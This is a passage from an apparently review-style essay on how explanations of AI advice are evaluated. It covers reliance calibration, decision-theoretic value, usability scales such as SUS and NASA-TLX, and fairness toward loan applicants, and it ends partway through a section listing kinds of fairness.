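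The interventions in these experiments also had mixed effects. The review counts seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Second opinions and cognitive forcing did well, although *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. Explanations based on features or examples were among the methods with no effect. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and they are weak evidence about experienced loan officers because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

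### Confidence scores or explanations?

A confidence score shows more directly when the model is likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested one with 72 online workers. The workers guessed whether people in the 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people, spread evenly over five levels of model confidence. They gave their own answer first, then chose between it and the model's. Half were told how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

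Participants who did not see the model's confidence chose its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated case by case, but their final answers were no more accurate. On average, participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. Knowing that the model was unsure did not help participants much, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them and they had no better answer.

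In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of each fact's contribution instead of the confidence figure. Zhang and colleagues thought a chart with no dominant bar might warn people that a prediction was unreliable, but the charts had no detectable effect on when people chose the model. Nine people are too few to show that explanations can't calibrate trust, so the experiment is better evidence for confidence scores than against explanations. Later work doesn't always favour the scores either. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect.

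Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the best form of support varied between tasks. They first had 27 students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students' accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

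A separate experiment with 100 students compared several kinds of support on such puzzles. The AI was right on six out of ten puzzles. Students got 24.6% right without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Explanations written by a language model, heatmaps and probabilities for each option did not differ significantly from the AI's answer alone. Students corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors when shown probabilities and 16.2% when shown written explanations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

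The results were very different for 80 students who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
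| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people follow right advice and correct wrong advice. Only the group given these explanations was more accurate than the AI alone, and even they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. The probabilities may also have been less useful for the logic questions because the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The experiments cannot separate these causes, since the two tasks used different AI models as well as different explanations, but they are evidence against using one form of support for every task.

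### When nobody can know the right choice

Loan outcomes are noisy, so an officer often can't know the right choice when she makes it. Fok and Weld imagine two identical applications that get the same recommendation, but only one of the borrowers repays. If appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, the officer should have followed the model in one case and not in the other, though she had no way to tell them apart.

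Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and prefer strategy-graded reliance. By that standard, the officer should follow the model whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the model is right 99.999% of the time, she should defer to it, and deferring is not a mistake even if the model turns out to be wrong in her case.

They are right about single decisions. The ratios are more useful for comparing groups, because two groups of officers judging the same old loans face the same bad luck. Schemmer and colleagues accept that random errors make a perfect score unattainable. A relative self-reliance of 0.40 doesn't by itself show that an officer was careless, since perhaps nobody could have done much better with the same files. To find out, the bank needs to know the best result she could have achieved with the information she had. *A Decision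 Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses such a benchmark to reanalyse an earlier experiment, and finds that failing to tell cases apart hurt people's performance more than following the AI too much or too little overall.

The strategy-graded standard still requires the officer to estimate whether they or the AI is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld think explanations help with this only if they let people check the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace it. A bar chart of credit use and recent inquiries doesn't let the officer check whether an applicant will repay. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that the ability to check isn't essential, because an explanation can also be informative if it correlates with the prediction and the facts of the case. An officer might learn, for example, that the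 model is often wrong when one bar is much longer than the others.

Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right, and they classify the rest themselves. Their reliance is equally good, but a bank would much rather employ Avery, whose accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, than Blake, whose accuracy rises from 50% to 55%.

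### Trust as a readiness to stop checking

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* raises a different, philosophical problem. It argues that people can't fully trust a system and also make good use of its explanations. Trusting something, in this sense, means putting questions about its reliability out of mind, as most people do with a ladder they climb every day. Explanations are useful only to someone still asking those questions. If explanations win the officer's trust, she will stop examining them, and they will no longer help her catch errors.

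*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a small piece of evidence that fits this worry. Participants who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. These associations don't show whether the use or the reliance came first, but they suggest that people don't always read explanations critically.

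Trusting a model conflicts less with questioning it if trust means only expecting the model to help. An officer can expect the model to be right nine times in ten and still look for the cases it gets wrong. The argument for calibrated reliance requires only this weaker kind of trust. Trust and questioning are still hard to combine in practice, because a busy officer can't question every score, and a long run of accurate scores gives her little reason to try.

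*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* suggests dividing trust and deliberation between different people. A bank could have a risk team study explanations across thousands of loans and tell loan officers which kinds of application to check by hand. The officers could then accept the AI's scores for the rest without much thought. This would save time, but the bank could miss new kinds of error in the applications accepted this way, because the officers would no longer be looking for them.

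## The case for counting only better decisions

Avery and Blake relied on their AI equally well but had very different accuracy. An employer who cares about accuracy could ignore reliance and measure how accurate the decisions are. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman defend this approach in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, and they count understanding and trust only if they lead to that improvement.

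Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* gives a practical reason for this. When an explanation fails to improve people's decisions, the explanation may be bad, or the task may be one where no explanation could have helped. To find out which, researchers need to know how good the decisions could have been.

### A biopsy as a decision problem

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test, for a patient who may have a disease. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use this example and describe the choice in four parts:

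- The state is the fact that matters but that the doctor doesn't know: whether the patient has the disease.
- The actions are her options: biopsy or no biopsy.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. Here a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill.
- A signal is anything she sees before choosing, such as a scan, a model's risk score or an explanation.

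The ideal rational agent is an imaginary decision-maker who knows how common each state is and how often each signal accompanies it. It can't see the state, but it uses the signal to work out the probability of disease and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody with the same information can expect to do better, so the agent's score is an upper limit for real people.

Say 40% of patients have the disease. With no signal, a biopsy has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and no biopsy has 0.5. The agent orders no biopsies and scores 0.5. Now suppose a scan splits the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk and one with a 10% risk. The agent orders biopsies for the first group, scoring 0.7 on average, and none for the second, scoring 0.5. The overall average is

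0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

The scan is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A perfect scan would be worth 0.2, since the agent would then score 1 for the 40% who are ill and 0.5 for the rest, for an average of 0.7.

A scan that split the patients into risks of 45% and 35% would not change the doctor's decision, because a biopsy is only worthwhile above 50%. Guo, Ustun and Hullman would therefore say that the scan has no value for this decision. Someone who puts understanding first might still value it, because the doctor would learn something true about each patient.

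### Why the ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

The loan officer's bar chart is calculated from the application and the model's score. A perfect reasoner who already has both can't learn anything more from the chart. If x is the application, ŷ the prediction and z the explanation, then x and ŷ together fix z. The probability of each state s is therefore the same with or without it:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

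The agent has the same beliefs, chooses the same action and gets the same expected utility. For the same reason, an agent who sees all of the model's inputs doesn't need the prediction either.

This is true of every explanation computed only from the inputs and the prediction, however faithful or well designed. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the task, not the explanation method, therefore sets the upper limit on performance. This limit doesn't apply to an explanation that brings in outside information, such as a medical guideline or an employer's record of the applicant's salary.

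Real people can benefit from a bar chart because they aren't ideal agents. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of limitation that an explanation could ease. Some people perceive the evidence imprecisely, like a doctor who overlooks a faint shadow on a scan until a heatmap marks it. Others have accurate beliefs but choose erratically, perhaps because they are short of time. They might judge when to adopt the model's answer by comparing the highlighted features with what they already know.

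A person who has no idea how the features relate to the outcome can't make that comparison and needs direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, each of which compares two scores. In the biopsy example, suppose doctors who see the scan and the model's prediction, but no explanation, order biopsies for half the patients. Of those patients, 60% have the disease, and 20% of the others do. The doctors score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Suppose they score 0.57 with an explanation.

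| Value | What it compares | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The ideal agent with the case's features, and the ideal agent with no signal | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | The ideal agent with the features, and the ideal agent who knows only what the doctors decided without the explanation | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Behavioural | Real doctors with the explanation, and real doctors without it | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

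The theoretic value measures whether looking at individual cases has much benefit in this task. The human-complementary value measures how much of that benefit people are still missing. Researchers can estimate both before they show anyone an explanation, and drop the task if either is close to zero. Estimating the behavioural value requires a randomised experiment. In the example, the doctors gained two-fifths of the benefit they had been missing when they saw the explanation, which is more informative than the figure of 0.02 alone.

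Guo, Ustun and Hullman also separate what the ideal agent can learn from the explanation by itself, its independent value, from what the agent could learn only from the case's features. They estimated these values for heart dysfunction, using hospital records, chest X-rays and the same utilities as above. The theoretic value was about 0.12. The ideal agent learned more from similar past cases than from LIME or SHAP, but every explanation by itself fell far short of 0.12, so a doctor would still have to look at the X-ray to get the rest.

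### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the three values to two older experiments. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the second, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive.

| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
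|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Highlights on important words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotels | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotels | Highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Books | Four kinds of highlights | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to 2 |
| Beers | Four kinds of highlights | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to 1 |

People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews. Their answers without an explanation gave the ideal agent only about a fifth of the value available in the task, so an explanation could have helped a great deal. For the book and beer reviews, almost none of the explanations gave the ideal agent any information beyond what people's own answers already provided. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that a check before the second experiment would have predicted its disappointing result. Such a check could spare researchers experiments that are unlikely to show a benefit, which would be useful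 because a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average. But they made this prediction after seeing the result, and the method still needs to be tested on new experiments.

The gain from random highlights is harder to explain. They produced a seven-point gain even though they marked nothing relevant, and their interval overlaps heavily with that of the real highlights. Much of the benefit of highlighting may therefore have had little to do with which words were important. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to defer to a model that was much more accurate than they were. A behavioural value counts such a gain the same as any other.

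### Designing explanations for the decision

If better decisions are the goal, designers can aim for them directly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, adapted SHAP to highlight the features that gave the model information people lacked. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that the AI could use them but people could hardly interpret them.

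Revising cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, by 5.88 with ordinary SHAP, and by 6.94 with the new highlights added to SHAP. When a second AI, about as accurate, used only the four features people could read, the error fell by just 5.31 points with the same kind of highlights. The highlights thus helped when the AI used information people didn't have. But the researchers had created that gap, and a bank would first have to find out whether its model and its officers differ in the same way.

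In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a language model to write explanations that lead to correct decisions. They first collected 21,263 judgements from volunteers, who read short posts, each with hints such as "Look for em dashes," and decided whether a human or an AI had written them. They used these judgements to build a simulator that predicted how people would respond to a given post and hint. They then rewarded the language model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

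In a new experiment with 1,277 people, accuracy was 50.2% with no hints and 63.8% with the trained hints. No other kind of hint did better than 55.2%, including one trained on 18,891 human judgements about which explanation was preferable. Designers who choose the explanations people like best may therefore do little to improve decisions.

It is less clear why the successful hints worked. For posts written by an AI, 81.4% of these hints pointed to typical signs of AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% of the hints from any other method. People may have learned to see the evidence, or they may have inferred the model's verdict from the hint and followed it. No group saw the model's plain verdict, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The difference doesn't matter if only decisions count, but it would matter to someone who wanted people to detect AI writing without help.

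In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use the ideal agent to study how an AI's wording can keep people from making full use of the information in its message. They define the loss as the gap between the score the agent would get with the message and the score people get with it. In their experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but across the AI models an average of 2.81% of answers went from right to wrong.

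Participants' comments suggest that striking phrases caused some of these changes. Bad advice must have caused some too, because people abandoned 10.3% of their right answers when the model was wrong. But they also abandoned 5.6% when the model was right, which fits the idea that wording can mislead people even when the conclusion is correct.

### Does the explanation have to let people check the answer?

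Fok and Weld also think that performance is a better target than appropriate reliance, but they expect an explanation to improve it only if people can use the explanation to check the AI's answer. A highlighted path through a maze isn't always enough to check an answer. If an AI says which of three exits is nearest, highlighting only the path to that exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare all three at a glance.

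To support this, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

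Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reply depends on separating an explanation's independent value from its other kinds of value. Fok and Weld's standard is close to independent value, and it leaves out how an explanation can help people use the features of a case.

The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Lai and Tan's experiment is among the failures on Fok and Weld's list, yet in the reanalysis its highlights produced a gain of ten points. Both assessments are correct, because the highlights made people more accurate than they had been without them, but not more accurate than the model. That improvement matters to a bank that must keep a person in charge, but a bank that could automate the decision will care whether people using the highlights are more accurate than the model.

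Decisions can also improve without verification. With the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 74.6% of the right advice, up from 69.9%, and overrode about as much of the wrong advice as before, although the explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

Evidence people can check seems to work differently. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies in the wrong explanations were each associated with less over-reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that a language model's justifications became better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones only when they included suitable outside information. As Guo, Ustun and Hullman say, an explanation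 can improve decisions without verification, but the improvement may then depend on the advice being mostly right.

### When there is no agreed right answer

The method's result depends on the utility function. If skipping the biopsy scored 0.75 instead of 0.5, the scan in the example would be worth nothing, because even a 70% risk would no longer justify a biopsy. Doctors disagree about such scores, and may consider a missed disease worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest comparing signals at every threshold for action. If one signal is at least as good as the other at every threshold, it is the better choice whatever the utilities. Otherwise, somebody still has to decide which mistakes matter most.

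The method also needs enough data with known outcomes. Every X-ray is unique, so an ideal agent could memorise each patient's outcome and appear perfect. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar X-rays, but the estimated limit then depends partly on the grouping.

Participants in an experiment need to know the decision problem too. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to have found bias in AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the task. In the others, the apparent bias may have been a reasonable response to unclear instructions.

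Fairness is harder to fit into the method, because a bank has no record of which past refusals were unfair. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one language model on toxic comments and another without them, then tested whether a language model acting as a judge could tell which was which. Descriptions of the five most important features inside the model raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. This is weak evidence about how much such descriptions would help human auditors. A real auditor also has to look for faults that nobody planted, without knowing whether there are any.

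Hullman mentions that a rejected applicant also has a decision to make, such as whether to put effort into changing her application. The method could measure an explanation's value by how much it improves that decision. But the method has no obvious way to value her right to know why the bank refused her, which she may have even if she could do nothing to change the result.

A reader of Hullman's post raised a related problem. Suppose a loan officer learns that the model rejected an applicant partly because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan for that reason, even if the risk estimate was accurate. Measured by repayments, the explanation may have made the decision worse. But it gave the officer a reason to think that repayment was not the only thing that mattered, and it did so without misleading them about the risk. Hullman agreed that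 a fuller account should cover cases like this, where the decision problem is wrongly specified.

Skill poses a different difficulty because the benefit comes later. An explanation that doesn't improve today's decision might help the officer learn to judge next year's applications without the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's method could in principle treat those later decisions as the task. The bank would then have to compare months of unassisted work by officers who had and hadn't seen explanations, and wait for the loans to be repaid or default.

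## The case for putting usability first

People who put usability first start from the point that an explanation, however good, won't improve a loan officer's understanding, decisions or skill if she ignores it, misreads it or has no time for it.

Suppose a reviewer has forty applications to assess, and a detailed report would raise her accuracy by 5 percentage points on those for which she reads it. With that workload she reads it for one in ten, so her overall accuracy rises by 0.5 points. A two-line summary adds only 2 points when she reads it, but she reads it for eight in ten, so her overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. An experiment that made her read every explanation would wrongly favour the report.

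Working professionals have little time to spare, even for research. An article on AIhub describes a test with fraud analysts, who had to take time from their regular work to participate. LIME, SHAP and a third popular explanation method all failed to improve the analysts' decisions. The test shows that popular methods can fail to help the people who would use them at work, though it doesn't show that the explanations were too burdensome.

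### A few causes, and the right contrast

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn what people want from an explanation. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them.

The officer may ask why the model put an applicant's risk at 34% when the average is 15%, or why this applicant is over the limit when a similar one last week was not. If both applicants used 78% of their available credit, heavy credit use can't explain why only one is over the limit, even though it is the longest bar on the chart. The explanation has to be something that differs between them, such as the number of recent inquiries.

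People also leave out causes they take for granted. When asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they mention the faulty seals but not the oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch.

Selecting causes makes an explanation quicker to read but less complete. If the officer's chart showed only its two longest bars, they would account for a rise from the 15% average to 36%, which is close to the real score. But she would no longer see that the model had counted steady income in the applicant's favour. She might then approve the loan because of that income, counting it twice.

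Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues that tested this trade-off with song recommendations. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the system worked, but took more effort to follow. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification, so cutting too much can also make an explanation harder to use. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm people, though Miller points out that the last conflicts with the first two.

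People can also prefer the wrong causes. In one experiment, participants preferred pregnancy to three separate causes as an explanation for a woman's weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Lombrozo later found that people tended to choose a single disease even when the figures made a combination of diseases more likely, although the figures did weaken this preference. People also accept explanations more readily when they fit existing beliefs. A designer who selects causes for simplicity and familiarity may therefore leave out the unusual detail that would have made the officer suspicious of a bad score.

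One compromise is to show the main causes first and the full chart on request. Miller gives another reason to let people ask for explanations. They need fewer as they learn how a system behaves, and one shown beside every decision may distract them.

### What usability measures capture and miss

On the System Usability Scale (SUS), people rate how far they agree with ten statements, such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". The score gives a quick overall impression, but UXPA Magazine's *SUStisfied?* warns that it predicts only about 10% of task performance and gives little indication of what to fix. Researchers originally used the questionnaire after videotaped tests and went back to the tape when a score was low. The HRI Scale Database, which checks questionnaires against guidelines for developing them, rates the SUS at 23% in its entry *System Usability Scale (SUS)*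 (2025).

SUS also covers the whole system, so the officer could give a tidy screen a high score without ever having looked at the explanation. The System Causability Scale adapts SUS to explanations, but according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), its only validation was a small pilot study in medicine.

NASA-TLX measures how demanding people find a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers often combine the six ratings into one number. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reports the criticism that this can hide the separate sources of workload. If an explanation takes more mental effort but makes the officer less frustrated, the total may not change. A low total could mean either that the explanation took little effort to understand or that nobody read it.

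There are also doubts about what the scale measures. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. They also ran an experiment comparing NASA-TLX with another workload questionnaire, and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing or that either was sensitive enough for typical interface research. They recommend using NASA-TLX with caution.

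Researchers often measure satisfaction with explanations themselves using a scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The scale defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so it largely measures perceived understanding. The eight-statement version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also includes statements that the explanations are detailed, complete and useful, and that they let users judge when to trust the model. An officer can agree with that last statement and still be bad at judging when to trust the model.

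Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a research meeting whether the scale's statements suited the purpose, and most did well. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Some of the bad explanations also contained false statements, which made the test fairly easy.

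*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a harder test of whether satisfaction ratings can reveal that an explanation is true but empty. In the study, 189 Americans chose the best age for fictitious people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. In ten practice cases, all of them saw the right answer after choosing. A third also got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got no explanation.

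In ten further cases without help, people who had seen useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. On this measure, useful explanations were statistically significantly better than empty ones, but not significantly better than none. Satisfaction with the AI was equivalent in the two groups that got explanations and had almost no correlation with accuracy.

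Other ratings in the experiment were more informative. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of 0.39 in magnitude). So did people who thought the explanations had helped them understand, though this link was slightly weaker. Asking people whether they feel prepared may therefore be more useful than asking whether they liked the AI, but neither rating can replace a test.

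Time per decision directly measures a real burden on users, but a fast decision can mean that the explanation was clear or that nobody read it. Continued use comes closest to what advocates of usability care about. A bank could check its software logs to see whether officers still open the explanation after six months. The logs would not show whether the explanation helped them or, if it appears automatically, whether they read it.

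### When preferences point the wrong way

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether designers can rely on people's preferences. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat exceeded a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right three times out of four. It explained its answer with four pictures of similar meals for half the meals, and with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

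In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer (forward simulation). Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with advice from the AI, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
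| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The proxy task wrongly predicted which kind of explanation people would prefer in the decision task, and it did not show that the two kinds would differ when the AI was wrong. In the decision task, people preferred the kind that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds, since the AI was usually right. Explanations did help overall. People were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 46% without any AI.

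Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people's preferences changed because people avoid mental effort when they can. To predict the AI's answer, people had to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. When they made the decision themselves, they could skim the explanation.

A third study, with 11 people, supports this idea. They did the same decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations. Designers often test interfaces by asking people to think aloud, so they could choose an explanation that works differently when people use it in silence.

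Judging meals from photographs is very different from judging loans, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. In the later experiment on spotting AI-written posts, people's preferences were also a poor guide to what helped them.

### More time for the same accuracy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured how much time explanations add. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 responses on each of five versions of the screen. The AI, a version of GPT-4, was right on 16 of every 20.

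| Screen | Seconds per judgement: tutors / others | Accuracy: tutors / others |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.7 / 7.2 | 69.6% / 71.4% |
| AI's verdict | 5.9 / 6.9 | 70.3% / 74.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 10.3 / 11.9 | 72.6% / 74.8% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 11.1 / 12.6 | 70.7% / 76.2% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 11.9 / 12.1 | 72.9% / 76.8% |

Each judgement took about 75% longer with written reasons than with the verdict alone, but neither the reasons nor the highlights significantly improved accuracy. On average, both groups were also less accurate than the AI on every screen.

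Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance on the AI and reduced under-reliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either. When the AI was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time if they saw only its verdict and 75.0% if they also saw reasons. When the AI was right, their error rate was 20.6% with the verdict alone and 15.6% with reasons.

A bank with these results would have good reason to show the verdict alone, unless the explanation served some other goal. The explanation would add only four or five seconds to each loan decision, but with no reliable benefit to the officer. Chen and colleagues also wonder whether teachers working late at night would read the reasons at all. If they didn't, the explanation would take less of their time but could hardly help them.

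### Usability in healthcare studies

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI models. Most participants had medical training.

| What the researchers assessed | Studies, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Cognitive load | 20 |
| Intention to use | 15 |
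| Efficiency, meaning speed | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Willingness to give the system control | 2 |

Only five of the 20 studies of cognitive load used NASA-TLX, and nine used their own questionnaires. Some studies used the System Usability Scale (SUS) or Hoffman's scale, but most used new questions, and almost none reused questions from earlier work. This makes it hard to compare how easy explanations were to use across studies. Samples were also often small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

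The main practical argument for usability is that busy doctors abandon tools that burden them. This is plausible but largely untested, because most studies tested a prototype on a single occasion. In a one-off test, researchers can only ask doctors whether they intend to use the tool, and the answers may change after a month of crowded shifts. Participants mentioned time pressure when they discussed whether explanations were useful. A suggestion from one study was to keep the full explanation for when a doctor wants it, such as when reviewing a decision later. Only one study specifically examined how well the explanations fitted into people's work.

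### Satisfaction as a condition for use

Defenders of satisfaction ratings can accept all these findings and still argue that an explanation has to satisfy people to help them, because people won't keep using one they dislike. This argument doesn't require satisfaction to prove that an explanation helps.

This reply is enough when people are free to ignore the explanation and other tests have shown that it helps those who use it. If two explanations improve officers' decisions equally, the bank should choose the one they prefer. A very poor rating is also a good reason to redesign an explanation before paying for a larger experiment. But the reply is not enough when nobody has tested whether the explanation helps, because people may give a good rating to one as empty as those about Social Security.

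If satisfaction matters only as a condition for use, designers need only enough of it to make officers willing to use the explanation. Making the explanation more pleasant after that won't by itself improve officers' decisions, and could make them worse if the designer removes details that reveal the model's mistakes.

Dislike also doesn't always stop people from using something. A bank can require officers to record their own judgement before they see the score. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which can reduce over-reliance even when people dislike it. But the bank can't make a rejected applicant read a refusal letter, and she can throw it away if she finds it confusing.

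## The case for putting fairness and the right to contest first

People who put fairness first think decision-makers owe an explanation to the decision subject, the person the decision is about. In their view, a bank should give a rejected loan applicant a clear refusal letter even if the explanation does nothing to make the loan officer more accurate.

The applicant may also notice mistakes that nobody at the bank can. Suppose two of the three credit inquiries on her file belong to someone else with the same name. The officer can't tell that from the file, but the applicant would notice as soon as a letter mentioned three inquiries. Telling her that the model is right about most people wouldn't address her complaint.

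An institution that can upend someone's plans with a refusal arguably has to justify its decisions to them, even when it has made no mistake. This is a claim about what the bank owes the applicant, so no experiment on accuracy could refute it.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want a remedy rather than an explanation. They thought outside audits might protect people better. This is a good argument for audits, but an audit of ten thousand loans could easily miss that one applicant's file includes two credit inquiries that belong to somebody else.

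### The applicant, the auditor and the officer

The applicant needs reasons specific to her so that she can challenge the decision if the inquiries aren't hers and, if they are, see what to change before she applies again.

An auditor looking for discrimination needs to compare many decisions. A bank could give every refused applicant in one neighbourhood a true and specific reason while turning people down there at twice the rate it does elsewhere, and no single applicant's letter would reveal the pattern.

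The officer has to avoid adding her own bias. Suppose she overrules the score for 20% of the applicants just above the limit in one group, but for only 5% of similar applicants in another. Her decisions could be unfair even if the scores were not. An explanation might help by showing her which facts the score already reflects. It might also give her an excuse, because a chart with bars pointing both ways gives some support to either decision.

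### Outcomes, procedures and information

People can judge a lending decision by three kinds of fairness:

- Outcome fairness concerns who gets the loans and who bears the cost of the errors.
- Procedural fairness concerns how the bank decides: whether it uses accurate and relevant facts, applies the same rules to everyone and lets people correct mistakes.
- Informational fairness concerns what the bank tells people: whether its reasons are honest, specific and prompt.

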